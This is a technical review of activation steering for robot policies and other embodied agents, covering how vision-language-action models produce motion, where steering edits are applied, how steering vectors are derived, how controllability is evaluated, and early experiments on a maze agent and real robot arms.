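# Activation steering of robots and other embodied agents: what linear interventions control and where they fail

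## Robot policies and how steering acts on them

Activation steering changes a trained neural network's behavior by editing the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers developed the method on language models and later applied it to robots, where the network is a *policy*, a function from what the robot senses to how it moves next. To make a robot arm carry a full cup lower, or take a mug by its handle, someone can try adding a fixed list of numbers to the policy's internal state every time it runs. The alternative, retraining, is rarely practical because the models are large and robot demonstrations are expensive to collect, as Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*.

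The simplest edits are linear, which means they add a vector or multiply by a matrix. Researchers disagree about whether such edits are enough for a robot. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) concludes that linear edits steer robot policies reliably while the robot still does its job. *DiMaS* (Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues, 2026), which covers one of the same models, concludes that a linear function can read features of the motion out of the network but that linear edits change them poorly. Much of this disagreement arises because the two groups edited different parts of the network.

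### From pictures and words to motion

Most of the policies in these experiments are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA takes camera images, a written instruction and often the robot's joint readings, and outputs robot motions. Developers build one by taking a vision-language model, which can already answer questions about pictures, and training it further to imitate recorded demonstrations.

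The model cuts each image into patches and turns each patch and word fragment into a vector. Each position in the resulting sequence is a *token*, which can hold a word fragment, an image patch or a motor command. The tokens pass through a stack of *layers*. Each token has a running vector, called the *residual stream*. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors of other tokens, then adds the update to the running vector. A token's vector after a given layer is an *activation*.

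OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters that many steering studies use, has 32 layers and represents each token as 4,096 numbers at every layer, according to *ROCKET* (2026). It turns its camera image into 256 patch tokens (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025), so the image alone takes up about a million numbers per layer. A steering vector has to act on some of these numbers.

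How the model gets from activations to movement depends on the design, and two are common.

**Actions as tokens.** *OpenVLA* (2024) represents each motor command as seven tokens, one for each number in the command. The numbers give the change in the hand's position and orientation and the state of the gripper. OpenVLA divides each number's range, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, into 256 equal bins, and the bin labels replace the 256 least used entries in the language model's vocabulary. If the vertical movements in the data ran from −2 cm to +2 cm, one bin would be about 0.16 mm wide. The model generates the seven tokens one after another, the robot executes the command, and the camera supplies a new image. This cycle repeats about six times a second on one consumer graphics card.

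Binning works badly when a robot takes many commands per second. A two-armed robot folding shirts takes 14 numbers per command at 50 commands a second, which makes 700 tokens for one second of motion. Neighbouring commands are almost identical, so a model in training can score well by copying the last token. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by compressing the motion first, much as JPEG compresses a picture. It rewrites each second of movement as a sum of slow and fast waves, rounds the small waves away, and merges common combinations into single tokens, which reduces the 700 tokens to 53. The paper's policy, π0-FAST, is trained this way and outputs an *action chunk*, a short sequence of actions predicted at once.

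**Actions by flow matching.** π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, has no action vocabulary. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, attach a smaller *action expert* of 300 million parameters to a 3-billion-parameter *backbone*, the part that processes images and language. The expert starts with random noise in place of a chunk of 50 actions and refines it over ten denoising steps:

A ← A + 0.1 · f(A, o)

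Here A is the partly denoised chunk, o is the observation, and f is the expert's output, a direction from the noise towards actions like those in the demonstrations. For example, if one number in the chunk, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, starts as noise at −0.6 and the expert outputs 1.0 at every step, ten steps bring it to 0.4.

The backbone and expert are one transformer with two sets of weights, and they interact only in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. Action tokens can use information from the image and instruction tokens, but not the reverse. The backbone therefore needs to run only once per chunk, and the expert runs ten times on its stored results. This makes flow matching fast. Pertsch and colleagues measured about 100 milliseconds for a one-second chunk, compared with roughly 750 for π0-FAST.

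Later models vary the scheme. π0.5 first generates a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then a chunk of actions for that subtask. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, tested it in homes absent from its training data. SmolVLA has only 450 million parameters, about 100 million of them in the action expert. Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025), in *SmolVLA*, kept only the first 16 layers of its language model to save time.

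The designs have also become less distinct. OpenVLA-OFT, the variant that Jeong and colleagues steer, replaces OpenVLA's token output with a small network that outputs continuous numbers. The training recipe in *π∗0.6* (2025) combines compressed action tokens with flow matching, using a 4-billion-parameter backbone and an 860-million-parameter expert.

A policy can execute all or part of a chunk before *re-planning*, which means taking a new image and predicting again. π0 executes 16 actions (0.8 seconds) before re-planning on its slower robots and 25 actions (0.5 seconds) on its faster ones. In Shukor and colleagues' experiments, SmolVLA re-plans after every action in simulation, but only after all 50 on real robots. This difference matters when interpreting a steering result for SmolVLA, because the simulated policy gets fifty times as many chances to react to the edit's effects.

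### Where an edit goes in

The basic edit is one line:

h ← h + αv

The activation is h, the steering vector v has the same length as h, and the steering strength α scales v. A negative α reverses the direction of the edit. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) writes the same formula but labels h with a layer and a token position, because the edit is undefined until both are chosen. Flow-matching policies require further choices.

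An edit to π0's backbone happens once per action chunk and affects all ten denoising steps, because the action expert reuses the same stored backbone results at each step. An edit to the action expert is closer to the motion, and the researcher can apply it at only some denoising steps. Each step starts from the previous step's output, so later steps may amplify the effect of an early edit or smooth it away.

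In OpenVLA, the last layer determines which action token comes out. In π0, the action expert reads from the backbone at each layer, so an edit made after the backbone's final layer cannot affect the motion. The effect of a given α also depends on depth. Buurmeijer and colleagues saw weaker responses to edits in later layers, and suspect that part of the reason is that activations grow with depth, which makes a fixed vector a smaller share of them.

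Buurmeijer and colleagues add the same vector to every token in the layer, which they prove is the smallest total edit that moves the average activation by a given amount. As a result, image patches showing the table's edge get the same edit as patches showing the cup.

Khayatan and colleagues label each activation in the expert by its denoising step as well as its layer and token, and learn a separate intervention for each step. They reason that the network may represent an action that is still half noise differently from one that is nearly finished.

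### Where the vector comes from

The most common way to compute a steering vector is to take a difference of means, which is the average activation over examples that show the behaviour minus the average over examples that show its opposite. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) gave the standard version, known as CAA.

In a simplified example, each activation has three numbers instead of 4,096. Two moments of fast arm movement give the activations (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), and two moments of slow movement give (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0).

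- The fast mean is (3, 1, 1).
- The slow mean is (1, 2, 1).
- The steering vector v is fast minus slow: (2, −1, 0).

If the activation is (1, 2, 3) while the robot is running, the edit with α = 0.5 changes it to (2, 1.5, 3). The third number varied a lot in the examples, but it varied equally in both sets, so its entry in v is zero and the edit doesn't change it.

That cancellation makes the method useful, but it removes only what the two sets share, so any unintended difference between them also ends up in v. Panickssery and colleagues limited other differences by making each pair the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end. Robot recordings rarely come in such closely matched pairs. Khayatan and colleagues sort activations by the speed of the predicted action and keep the slowest and fastest tails. But a robot is likely to move fast when crossing empty space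 and slowly when closing on an object, in which case a "speed" vector built this way also partly encodes the absence of nearby objects.

A second source is a *linear probe*, a linear function trained to read a quantity such as arm height from activations. The probe computes w · h + b, where the weights w form a vector of the same length as h. Using w itself as the steering vector gives

w · (h + αw) + b = (w · h + b) + α‖w‖²

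so the edit raises the probe's reading by exactly α‖w‖², whatever h was. Buurmeijer and colleagues build a controller on this arithmetic that keeps the reading inside a target range. The guarantee covers the reading only. Whether the arm goes up is a separate, empirical matter, and the equation has nothing to offer on it.

The third source of vectors is the model's own weights, so computing them requires no examples. Every transformer layer contains a feed-forward block whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, called *value vectors*. The input normally sets the weighting. According to a summary by Khayatan and colleagues, Häon and colleagues (2025) selected clusters of value vectors in token-based VLAs and set their weighting by hand, and found early evidence that this affects speed and height. This method still requires someone to work out what each cluster does.

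*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) also lists steering vectors found by unsupervised methods and ones trained by an optimiser. For any v, a sensible control is to add a random vector of the same length, as *What Does Activation Steering Control?* does for language models, because a large enough change to the activations in any direction will alter the output.

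### The idea borrowed from language models

The additive recipe dates from August 2023, when Turner, Thiergart and colleagues published *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They subtracted a language model's activations on the word "Hate" from those on "Love" and added the difference while the model continued the prompt "I hate you because". The continuation turned affectionate. Earlier work had found steering vectors by optimisation, whereas this method needed only two short prompts and a subtraction. In December, Panickssery and colleagues averaged the differences over hundreds of prompt pairs. They tried every layer, found the strongest effect around layer 13 in the smaller of their two models, and observed that large values of α degraded the text.

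The usual justification for expecting an added vector to have a specific effect is the *linear representation hypothesis*. In the wording that Elhage and colleagues popularized in 2022, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. If "positive sentiment" is a direction, then moving along it should make the text more positive.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the claim that features are directions. The strong version, that *all* features are directions, is false. Language models, for instance, represent the days of the week on something like a circle, which is a natural shape for them because the week repeats. The weak version, that *some* features are directions, has plenty of supporting examples but is nearly impossible to refute, and success with one feature in one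 model is poor evidence about other features or models.

A more useful formulation, due to Park and colleagues, splits the hypothesis into three claims about a concept such as male versus female:

- the differences between all matched pairs (king and queen, man and woman) lie in one shared subspace;
- a linear probe can measure the concept;
- adding a steering vector can change it.

Park and colleagues proved that the three notions of linear representation can be unified under a suitable choice of inner product, the rule for measuring lengths and angles. This result is the closest thing to a theoretical justification for steering along the direction a probe reads, but Lee and colleagues stress that the proof covers only the last layer of a language model, just before the model scores possible next words. It therefore doesn't cover most robot steering, which happens in earlier layers, or flow-matching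 policies, which don't end by scoring words. For this reason, Jeong and colleagues set out to build a version for robots from scratch.

The survey also describes probes that Nanda and colleagues trained on a network that had learned the board game Othello. Probes for black versus white pieces were 62–75% accurate, while probes for "mine" versus "yours" reached 99%. The network encoded the pieces linearly, but by whose they were rather than by color. This matters when choosing what to steer, because a robot policy might likewise encode height above the target object more clearly than height above the table. A researcher who tested only height above the table would then report a failure.

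### What changes when the output is motion

Steering that changes a few words of a language model's output often leaves the meaning intact, but a gripper that arrives a centimetre too far left misses the handle. The effect of steering also depends on whether the policy outputs tokens or uses a flow-matching expert. In OpenVLA, a small push may leave the selected bin unchanged, while a slightly larger one switches it to another. In π0-FAST, each token describes waves that span a whole second, so changing one token can alter the entire movement. A flow-matching expert has no such thresholds, so its output can shift by any amount.

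Jeong and colleagues describe a loop in which the activation shapes the action, the action changes the physical state, and that state produces the next activation. If an edit adds 2 mm of upward movement to every action, the arm will be 10 cm too high after 50 actions unless something corrects it. The policy may move the arm back down, because the camera now shows that it is too high. But the view may also be unlike anything in the demonstrations, and the next actions may then be bad ones. The same v and α can produce a clean lift, no visible change or a dropped cup, and a test on single predictions cannot show which will happen. Language models also take their own output as input, but they can correct a sentence in the next one, whereas a robot may be unable to undo a physical action.

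Buurmeijer and colleagues note that editing a robot's activations cannot undo a choice the robot has already made. For example, once its fingers have closed on the rim of a mug, steering it towards the handle is pointless. But early in the reach, the activations may not yet show which grasp the robot will use, so waiting for a clear reading before steering risks acting too late.

Simulation is useful because the scene is easy to reset after a failed grasp. The usual choice is LIBERO, a set of 40 table-top tasks for one robot arm, in four suites of ten that vary the layout, the objects, the goal and the length of the task. LIBERO-PRO alters its scenes and layouts. DROID is a large collection of real-robot demonstrations recorded in many everyday settings, and the name also refers to the hardware platform on which researchers run steered policies. BridgeData V2 is another set of real-robot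 demonstrations, recorded at only five commands a second. Buurmeijer and colleagues use its data to probe OpenVLA.

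## What counts as dependable control

A paper's evidence that an edit controls a robot may be anything from a shifted probe reading to a hundred completed tasks. Buurmeijer and colleagues make the claim precise enough to test by defining it in terms borrowed from control theory. That field distinguishes two properties, neither of which implies the other. A system is *observable* if someone can work out its internal state from its outputs, and *controllable* if someone can drive that state to a chosen value through its inputs.

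### Observing and controlling a feature

A *feature* is any measurable property of the model's output or the robot's behavior, such as the greatest height a cup reaches or which object the gripper picks up. A *rollout* τ is one complete attempt at a task, and ξ(τ) is the value of feature ξ in that rollout.

- **Feature-observability:** a feature is observable at a layer if a single function f, applied to the layer's average activation, returns ξ(τ) for every input.
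- **Feature-controllability:** a feature is controllable to a target set C at a layer if a single function g, applied to the layer's activations, produces a rollout with ξ(τ) in C for every input.

If the aim is to carry a cup low, ξ could be its greatest height in centimetres and C every value below 10.

Both definitions would be nearly empty without the words "a single function". If the cup rises to 14 cm in one rollout, a function that always returns 14 reads that rollout perfectly but is useless for the next. Control has the same problem, because a layer holds so many numbers that a long enough search would probably find some edit that produces the desired motion in one scene, and the next scene would need a new search. A function that works throughout has to use something the network represents in the same way each time, but the vector it adds can vary. The controller that Buurmeijer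 and colleagues build on these definitions chooses its vector based on the current activation.

A claim about "every input" covers only the inputs in some collection, and the choice of collection can determine the result. In *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to read how far a drawer was open from the activations of SmolVLA and OpenVLA. On new recordings of a robot opening the drawer, the SmolVLA probe was off by 5.6 mm on average. They then moved the drawer in simulation while holding the arm's pose fixed, and the probe's reading changed only 18% as much as the drawer's actual position. In ordinary recordings the arm's pose predicts the drawer's position, so a probe can be accurate while barely responding to the drawer itself. The weak response may also be partly due to the new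 combinations of arm pose and drawer position being unlike anything in the probe's training data.

Buurmeijer and colleagues acknowledge that no real network meets the definitions exactly. They treat both as matters of degree, reporting how accurately f recovers the feature and how often g brings it into C. But the definition of controllability doesn't require the robot to do its task. An edit that freezes the arm satisfies it by keeping the cup below 10 cm. An edit that does nothing also satisfies it if what the robot would have done already falls in C.

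Buurmeijer and colleagues also distinguish features of one point in a rollout, such as upward movement in the current command, from features of the whole trajectory, such as which object the robot ends up carrying. A researcher can test the upward movement on thousands of recorded images without moving a robot. Testing the choice of object requires complete rollouts, because that choice depends on many actions and on how the policy reacts to their results.

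### Four claims about one edit

Steering papers make four claims that readers can easily run together:

1. The edit moved the probe's reading.
2. It changed the robot's next action.
3. It changed executed behaviour in the intended direction.
4. The robot still completed its task.

An edit can change a probe's reading without changing the robot's action. For example, an edit might raise a probe's reading of arm height from 10 to 20 cm, but the arm will move as before if the later layers take the height from the joint readings instead. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with π0.5 in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*. They trained probes to read how much of a task remained, then edited the first layer of the language backbone so that the probe's reading there moved ahead by a fifth of the task. Probes at the 17 later layers showed no change. The edit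 should have produced the actions the demonstration contained at that later moment, but the resulting actions were far from them.

An edit can change a robot's next action without changing its overall behaviour. Suppose an edit is meant to make the gripper take a mug by the handle, and it moves the next action 5 mm towards the handle. The policy then receives a new image, returns to its usual approach, and grasps the rim. A test that checks only single predictions would count this edit as a success.

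**Steering can change the behaviour as intended but make the task fail.** For example, a robot steered to carry a cup low might do so but knock it against the edge of the tray. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, in LIBERO experiments with a constant steering strength, strong edits cut task success from 71% without steering to as little as 1.8%.

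A steered robot may keep succeeding at its task only because the steering barely changes its behavior. Suppose an unsteered robot finishes 90 of 100 rollouts and keeps the cup below 10 cm in 20 of them. With a very weak controller, it finishes 90 and keeps the cup low in 21. This controller would rank higher on task success alone than one that kept the cup low much more often but caused a few more failures. A useful report therefore gives the rates of both task success and keeping the cup low, with and without steering.

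The rates of steering success and task success, measured separately, don't determine how often a robot achieves both. If 70% of rollouts keep the cup low and 70% finish the task, the share that does both could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, so those rollouts have to be counted directly.

How a paper defines success also matters. In their simulated test of lift height, Buurmeijer and colleagues require the robot to finish the original LIBERO task. In a hardware test, where the robot should choose a banana rather than a metal fork for a blender, success means only that it manipulates the object it chose. They did not evaluate whether it completed the blender task.

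### When a changed action misses the goal

*MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an edit that changes a robot's actions can be taken to have changed its goal. The test copied activations between two runs of the same model with different instructions. This is generous to the edit, because the network itself computed the copied values for the other instruction.

Li and colleagues tested Motus, a *world-action model*, which generates actions together with predicted future images. Each scene had one red, one blue and one green block, and the instruction specified either the red or the blue one. The 80 conditions combined 20 starting arrangements with both instructions and with the red and blue blocks in their original or swapped places. For each condition, they also ran Motus with the other instruction, keeping the images, robot state and random noise the same. They then copied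 that run's representation of the near future into the original run, at all 30 layers where the action tokens read it and at all ten denoising steps.

They measured how much the first 16 joint commands changed. They also calculated where those commands would take the grippers, and whether the motion now favoured the other instruction's block over the original one.

| What Li and colleagues changed | Change in joint commands (radians) | Shift in favour of the other block (mm, with 95% interval) |
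|---|---|---|
| The whole instruction | 0.096 | 2.53 (0.73 to 5.34) |
| Representation of the near future | 0.030 | 0.56 (−0.02 to 1.30) |
| "Understanding" tokens, scaled to the same size of edit | 0.080 | 1.33 (−1.56 to 4.05) |
| Near future, scrambled, same size of edit | 0.003 | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.16) |

Copying the representation of the future changed the commands ten times as much as a scrambled edit of the same size did, so the actions clearly depended on what it contained. But the interval for the shift towards the other block includes zero. Editing the "understanding" tokens changed the commands almost as much as a new instruction did, but we can't tell from the data whether the motion shifted towards the other block or away from it. Both edits would look effective if judged only by the middle column.

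A serious weakness of the experiment is that Motus barely follows these instructions to begin with. When Li and colleagues let it act, it touched the requested block under both instructions in only 1 of 40 pairs. The run they copied from therefore often headed for the same block as the original run, leaving little difference in goal to transfer. They also never executed the altered actions. The near-future representation may well influence the goal, and the interval only just reaches zero.

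A preliminary test of OpenVLA in *STAGE* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In each of 100 examples, the test copied the layer 16 activations from a second prompt, which named a different target, into the first. Without the edit, the actions for the two prompts were on average 1.29 apart, in the test's own units. The edit moved the action by 1.14 but left it 1.34 from the action for the new target, slightly farther than before. Only 37% of the edits moved the action towards that target.

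A better measure takes direction into account. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) compares the edited trajectory with the one the model produces when the instruction itself names the other object. A score of 0 means the edit did not move the trajectory toward that second one, and 1 means it moved it all the way there.

### Robust on recordings, fragile in execution

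All of these copying experiments ran in *open loop*, meaning that the researchers fed the model fixed observations and examined its output. In *closed-loop execution*, the model's output affects what it observes next. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) shows how far results from the two kinds of test can diverge. The study does not involve steering, and its small policies receive the object's position as numbers instead of camera images.

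Malili trained diffusion policies and plain feed-forward networks on two simulated tasks, with 200 human demonstrations per task. Diffusion policies produce actions by removing noise in steps, much as flow matching does. During training, random errors with a standard deviation of 6, 12 or 24 mm shifted the object's reported position, a common way to make a policy tolerate poor perception.

For the open-loop test, Malili shifted the reported position by 5 mm in recorded states and measured how much the action changed. The ratio α is this change divided by the change for a policy trained on exact positions. At α = 0.25, a 10 mm error in the reported position has the effect of a 2.5 mm error, so a low α looks like robustness.

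The policies achieve this by using the arm as a clue. Human demonstrators steer towards the object, so the arm's position reveals roughly where the object is, and the policy learns to trust that clue when the reading is noisy. Malili's formula for the balance is

α = V / (V + s²)

where s is the size of the noise in training and V is the variance of the error in the estimate based on the arm. For the diffusion policies on a task of picking up and placing a can, that error is about 6.9 mm. With 12 mm of noise, α = 47.6 / (47.6 + 144) ≈ 0.25, which matches the measurement.

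During execution, though, the policy itself moves the arm. If the reading is 10 mm off, the arm drifts towards the wrong place, and its position then supports the wrong reading. In all 15 policies that Malili could test meaningfully, a constant error in the reading shifted the robot's aim by more than α predicted. Eight of them met the study's criterion for following the error fully.

The diffusion policies on the can task also became worse at the task itself, even with perfect readings:

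| Noise in training (mm) | α in open loop | Task success in closed-loop execution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (by definition) | 100% |
| 6 | 0.53 | 88% |
| 9 | 0.35 | 76% |
| 12 | 0.25 | 65% |
| 18 | 0.14 | 38% |
| 24 | 0.09 | 22% |

The policy that looked most robust on recordings failed most often when it was run. Even with 12 mm of noise in the readings, which noise training is meant to handle, the noise-trained policies on this task did 12 to 72 percentage points worse than the one trained on exact positions.

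The relationship between α and success was first found retrospectively, so Malili tested it by using α to predict the success rates of the 9 and 18 mm policies before running them. The predictions were 76% and 40%, respectively. But the amount of training noise predicts success equally well, so low α may not cause the failures. The relationship was also weak for the feed-forward network.

*Let It Be Simple* (2026) reports a similar case from LIBERO, this time with a vision-language-action model. A policy without the robot's joint readings matched recorded demonstrations as closely as the full policy did, but it failed in closed-loop execution. When the experimenters restarted its failed attempts from just before the grasp, the full policy succeeded in 94% of them and the policy without joint readings in about 6%.

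### What a small number of trials can show

Closed-loop tests are slow, especially on hardware, so the samples are small. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) reports that fewer than 50 rollouts is common. Even a perfect score on so few rollouts doesn't rule out a considerable failure rate.

In the blender test, the steered robot chose the banana in all 50 rollouts. If the true rate of wrong choices is p, the chance of seeing none in 50 independent trials is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

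p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 6%, or roughly one fork in every 17 attempts. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. By the same rule, a bound of 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure.

The bound holds only for repetitions of the same test, so it does not extend to a new kitchen. Vincent and colleagues require independent trials under constant conditions, which rules out continuing until the results look good or testing into the evening as the light changes. For claims about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that the number of objects matters, not the number of rollouts. Fifty attempts with one banana provide evidence only about that banana.

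With 10 trials and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way, and 100 trials reduce it to about 10, according to *RoboLab* (2026). Comparing policies takes more trials. *Physical AI* (2026) estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 trials per policy.

Small numbers of rollouts make it especially hard to show that steering leaves task success intact. Suppose a robot succeeds in 45 of 50 rollouts without steering and 45 of 50 with it. The observed difference is zero, but its 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so steering could have lowered the true success rate by 10 points.

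Comparing steered and unsteered policies takes fewer rollouts when both start from identical scenes than when the two groups are independent. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that 57 pairs of rollouts with matching scenes are enough to detect a 20-point difference. Recording a graded score instead of pass or fail also helps, and it suits features such as lift height.

The length of a task matters too. Suppose that an edit carries a 1% chance of a fatal error each time the policy re-plans, and that a task takes 30 re-plans. If the errors are independent and the robot cannot recover from them, the chance of finishing is

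0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

If a task takes 30 re-plans and any error makes it fail, a robot with 99% accuracy on single predictions will complete the task 74% of the time, assuming errors are independent. A researcher who checked 50 single predictions would have a 61% chance of seeing no errors. To complete 95% of such tasks, the robot would need an error rate below 0.17% per re-plan. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1,750 single predictions without an error.

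## Adding a fixed direction: a maze agent and the first steered robots

Researchers tried activation steering on a maze-solving neural network two years before they tried it on robot arms. The network, which has 3.5 million parameters, receives a picture of a maze and moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning rather than from demonstrations, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese always lay in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

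Going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner therefore earned nearly the same reward. In 5,239 mazes where the cheese was away from the corner and the network had to choose between them, it reached the cheese 71% of the time and otherwise tended to head for the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to change where the network went by editing its activations.

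### The cheese vector

They ran the network twice on the same maze with the agent at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without. Both times they recorded the activations about halfway through the network, where it holds 128 grids, or *channels*, of 16 × 16 numbers each. The steering vector is the difference:

v = (activations with cheese) − (activations without cheese)

The two pictures differ only in the cheese, so v contains none of the unintended differences that arise when someone sorts robot recordings into fast and slow. Mini and colleagues then added αv to the agent's activations at every step.

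They tested the edit on 100 mazes, at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. Subtracting the vector (α = −1) made the move towards the cheese much less likely. Adding it (α = +1) did nothing, and tuning α made little difference.

They suggest that subtracting the vector hides the cheese from the agent. In all but a few of their examples, the steered agent moved just as it did in the same maze with no cheese. This would also help explain why adding the vector failed, since the network already has the cheese's position and a second copy adds no information. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese lay within about two squares of the original spot. It therefore seems to encode cheese at one particular place rather than a general pull towards cheese.

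A second vector had the opposite problem. Mini and colleagues altered a maze so that its path reached further into the top-right corner, and subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. Adding this vector drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. So each vector worked with only one sign of α, although the formula h + αv allows both.

### Redirecting the agent through a few channels

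Mini and colleagues also inspected the 128 channels by eye and found 11 with high values at the cheese's position. They tested these channels by replacing their values with those from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the splitting point changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese somewhere else, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's position, along with a little other information.

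They then chose a square and set the number at the matching grid point in channel 55 to +5.5. The agent often walked to that square and left the real cheese alone, even though they had changed only one number out of 32,768.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to the target. Averaged over all squares in 13 × 13 mazes, the score was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for a smaller edit to all 11 channels. These scores sound higher than they are. On a ten-step path with a score of 0.695, the chance of walking straight to the target is

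0.695¹⁰ ≈ 0.026

or about 3%, although an agent that dawdles or doubles back may still get there. Squares far from the usual route to the corner were the hardest to reach. Moving the actual cheese to the target worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

A follow-up post, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, examined an agent with several targets and found no such specialised channels. The agent's network marked regions of interest with strongly negative activations, which became more positive as the agent collected things.

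### Finding directions by the words they promote

It is harder to rerun a robot demonstration with one thing changed than to do the same with a maze. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoided this problem with a four-step method that takes directions from the model's weights.

**Split the layer into a sum.** A feed-forward block, as described earlier, outputs a weighted sum of fixed value vectors w:

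FFN(x) = m₁(x)·w₁ + m₂(x)·w₂ + m₃(x)·w₃ + …

Each weight m is the activation of one neuron and depends on the input x. OpenVLA has about 352,000 of these pairs across its layers.

**Each value vector is projected onto the vocabulary.** A language model ends with an output matrix that turns its final vector into one score per vocabulary entry. Value vectors have the same length as that final vector, so the matrix can score them too. For instance, if the vocabulary were only "up", "plate" and "down", an "up" vector might score them 2, 0 and −1, which convert to probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. The top tokens for a real value vector from π0-FAST are "low", "Low", "lower", "LOW" and "lows".

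Häon and colleagues grouped the vectors by meaning, which they did by hand for some tests. For others, they averaged the embeddings of each vector's top five tokens, weighted by probability, and clustered these averages with a nearest-neighbour algorithm. They then picked the cluster closest to a word such as "up".

**Override the neurons.** While the robot runs, every chosen neuron's activation is replaced by the same constant α. The edit changes the layer's output by

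Σ (α − mᵢ(x))·wᵢ

summed over the chosen neurons. With α = 10, a neuron that would have been at 3 contributes an extra 7w, while one that would have been at 12 loses 2w. So this isn't quite the same as adding a fixed vector. What stays fixed is the total contribution of the chosen neurons, whatever the camera shows.

### OpenVLA in simulation

Häon and colleagues first tested OpenVLA on the ten long tasks in LIBERO, with ten rollouts per task for each setting. They built "fast" and "slow" clusters of 10 or 20 value vectors and tried six strengths from 2 to 20. On average, the hand moved 27.7% further with the fast cluster than with the slow one. In one setting, it moved 148.5% further.

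This figure compares the fast cluster with the slow one, not either with the unsteered robot, so it doesn't show which cluster caused the difference. Häon and colleagues report ten matched comparisons, all significant at p < 0.001, with effect sizes from −0.091 to 1.419 standard deviations. The negative value means that in at least one setting the fast cluster produced slightly less movement than the slow one. An effect that small would not normally reach p < 0.001 with 100 pairs of rollouts. The test probably counted single time steps as independent observations, even though each step depends on the one before.

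A second experiment tested where in the network to make the edit. An "up" cluster drawn from all layers moved the hand by an average of 0.098 along the y axis, compared with 0.086 for a cluster from the later half of the layers and only 0.007 for one from the earlier half.

Häon and colleagues report no task success rates for these experiments. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* re-ran their method on OpenVLA and found that strengths of 5 and 10 barely changed average height or speed. The collapse in task success mentioned earlier occurred at a strength of 20.

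### π0-FAST on a real arm

The hardware test used π0-FAST on a UR5, a common industrial arm. The model couldn't do the tasks on this arm without further training, so Häon and colleagues fine-tuned it on two small sets of demonstrations:

- **Height:** the robot puts a toy penguin in a basket. The 75 demonstrations had 25 low, 25 medium and 25 high lifts.
- **Speed:** the robot puts a toy seal on a plate. The 120 demonstrations were evenly divided between slow, medium and fast.

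The instructions never mentioned height or speed, so the model had no labels connecting the word "low" to low lifts, which made the test cleaner. The test was also easier, because the model had just been trained on exactly the variations that the steering was supposed to bring out.

Each cluster had six value vectors, chosen by keyword, and the strength was always 10. The controls were no edit, an extra word in the prompt, and six randomly chosen value vectors at the same strength. Each condition had ten rollouts.

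The "low" cluster produced the lowest lifts and the "slow" cluster the smallest movements. The random vectors had little effect, which is evidence that the choice of vectors mattered, although Häon and colleagues used only one random set. But the "high" and "fast" clusters also had little effect. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already represent its normal motion as high and fast. For height, that would require the unsteered robot to lift near the top of its demonstrated range, even though two thirds of the demonstrations were low or medium.

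In the speed test, Häon and colleagues computed the action under every condition at each step, but the robot executed only the unsteered one. The test was therefore in effect open loop, and did not show whether the "slow" cluster would have slowed the arm over a whole task. Of the four clusters, only "low" changed executed motion in a measured test. The project's web page, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision Language Action Models* (2025), gives a more favorable account than the paper's measurements, describing the robot as working higher with the "high" cluster and faster with the "fast" one.

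### Red and yellow chips on Mobile ALOHA

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) later tried the same method on a different robot. They used one arm of a Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on wheels, with a version of π0.5 they had fine-tuned to approach either red or yellow chips on a table.

They projected the value vectors in the backbone onto the vocabulary and chose six for each colour. The seed words for red were "red", "crimson", "scarlet" and "reddish", and those for yellow included "gold" and "amber". The robot's instruction, "Approach the chips", named no colour, so that only the steering could favour one. They steered at a strength of 10, again used six random vectors as the control, and ran ten rollouts per condition with the chip positions balanced.

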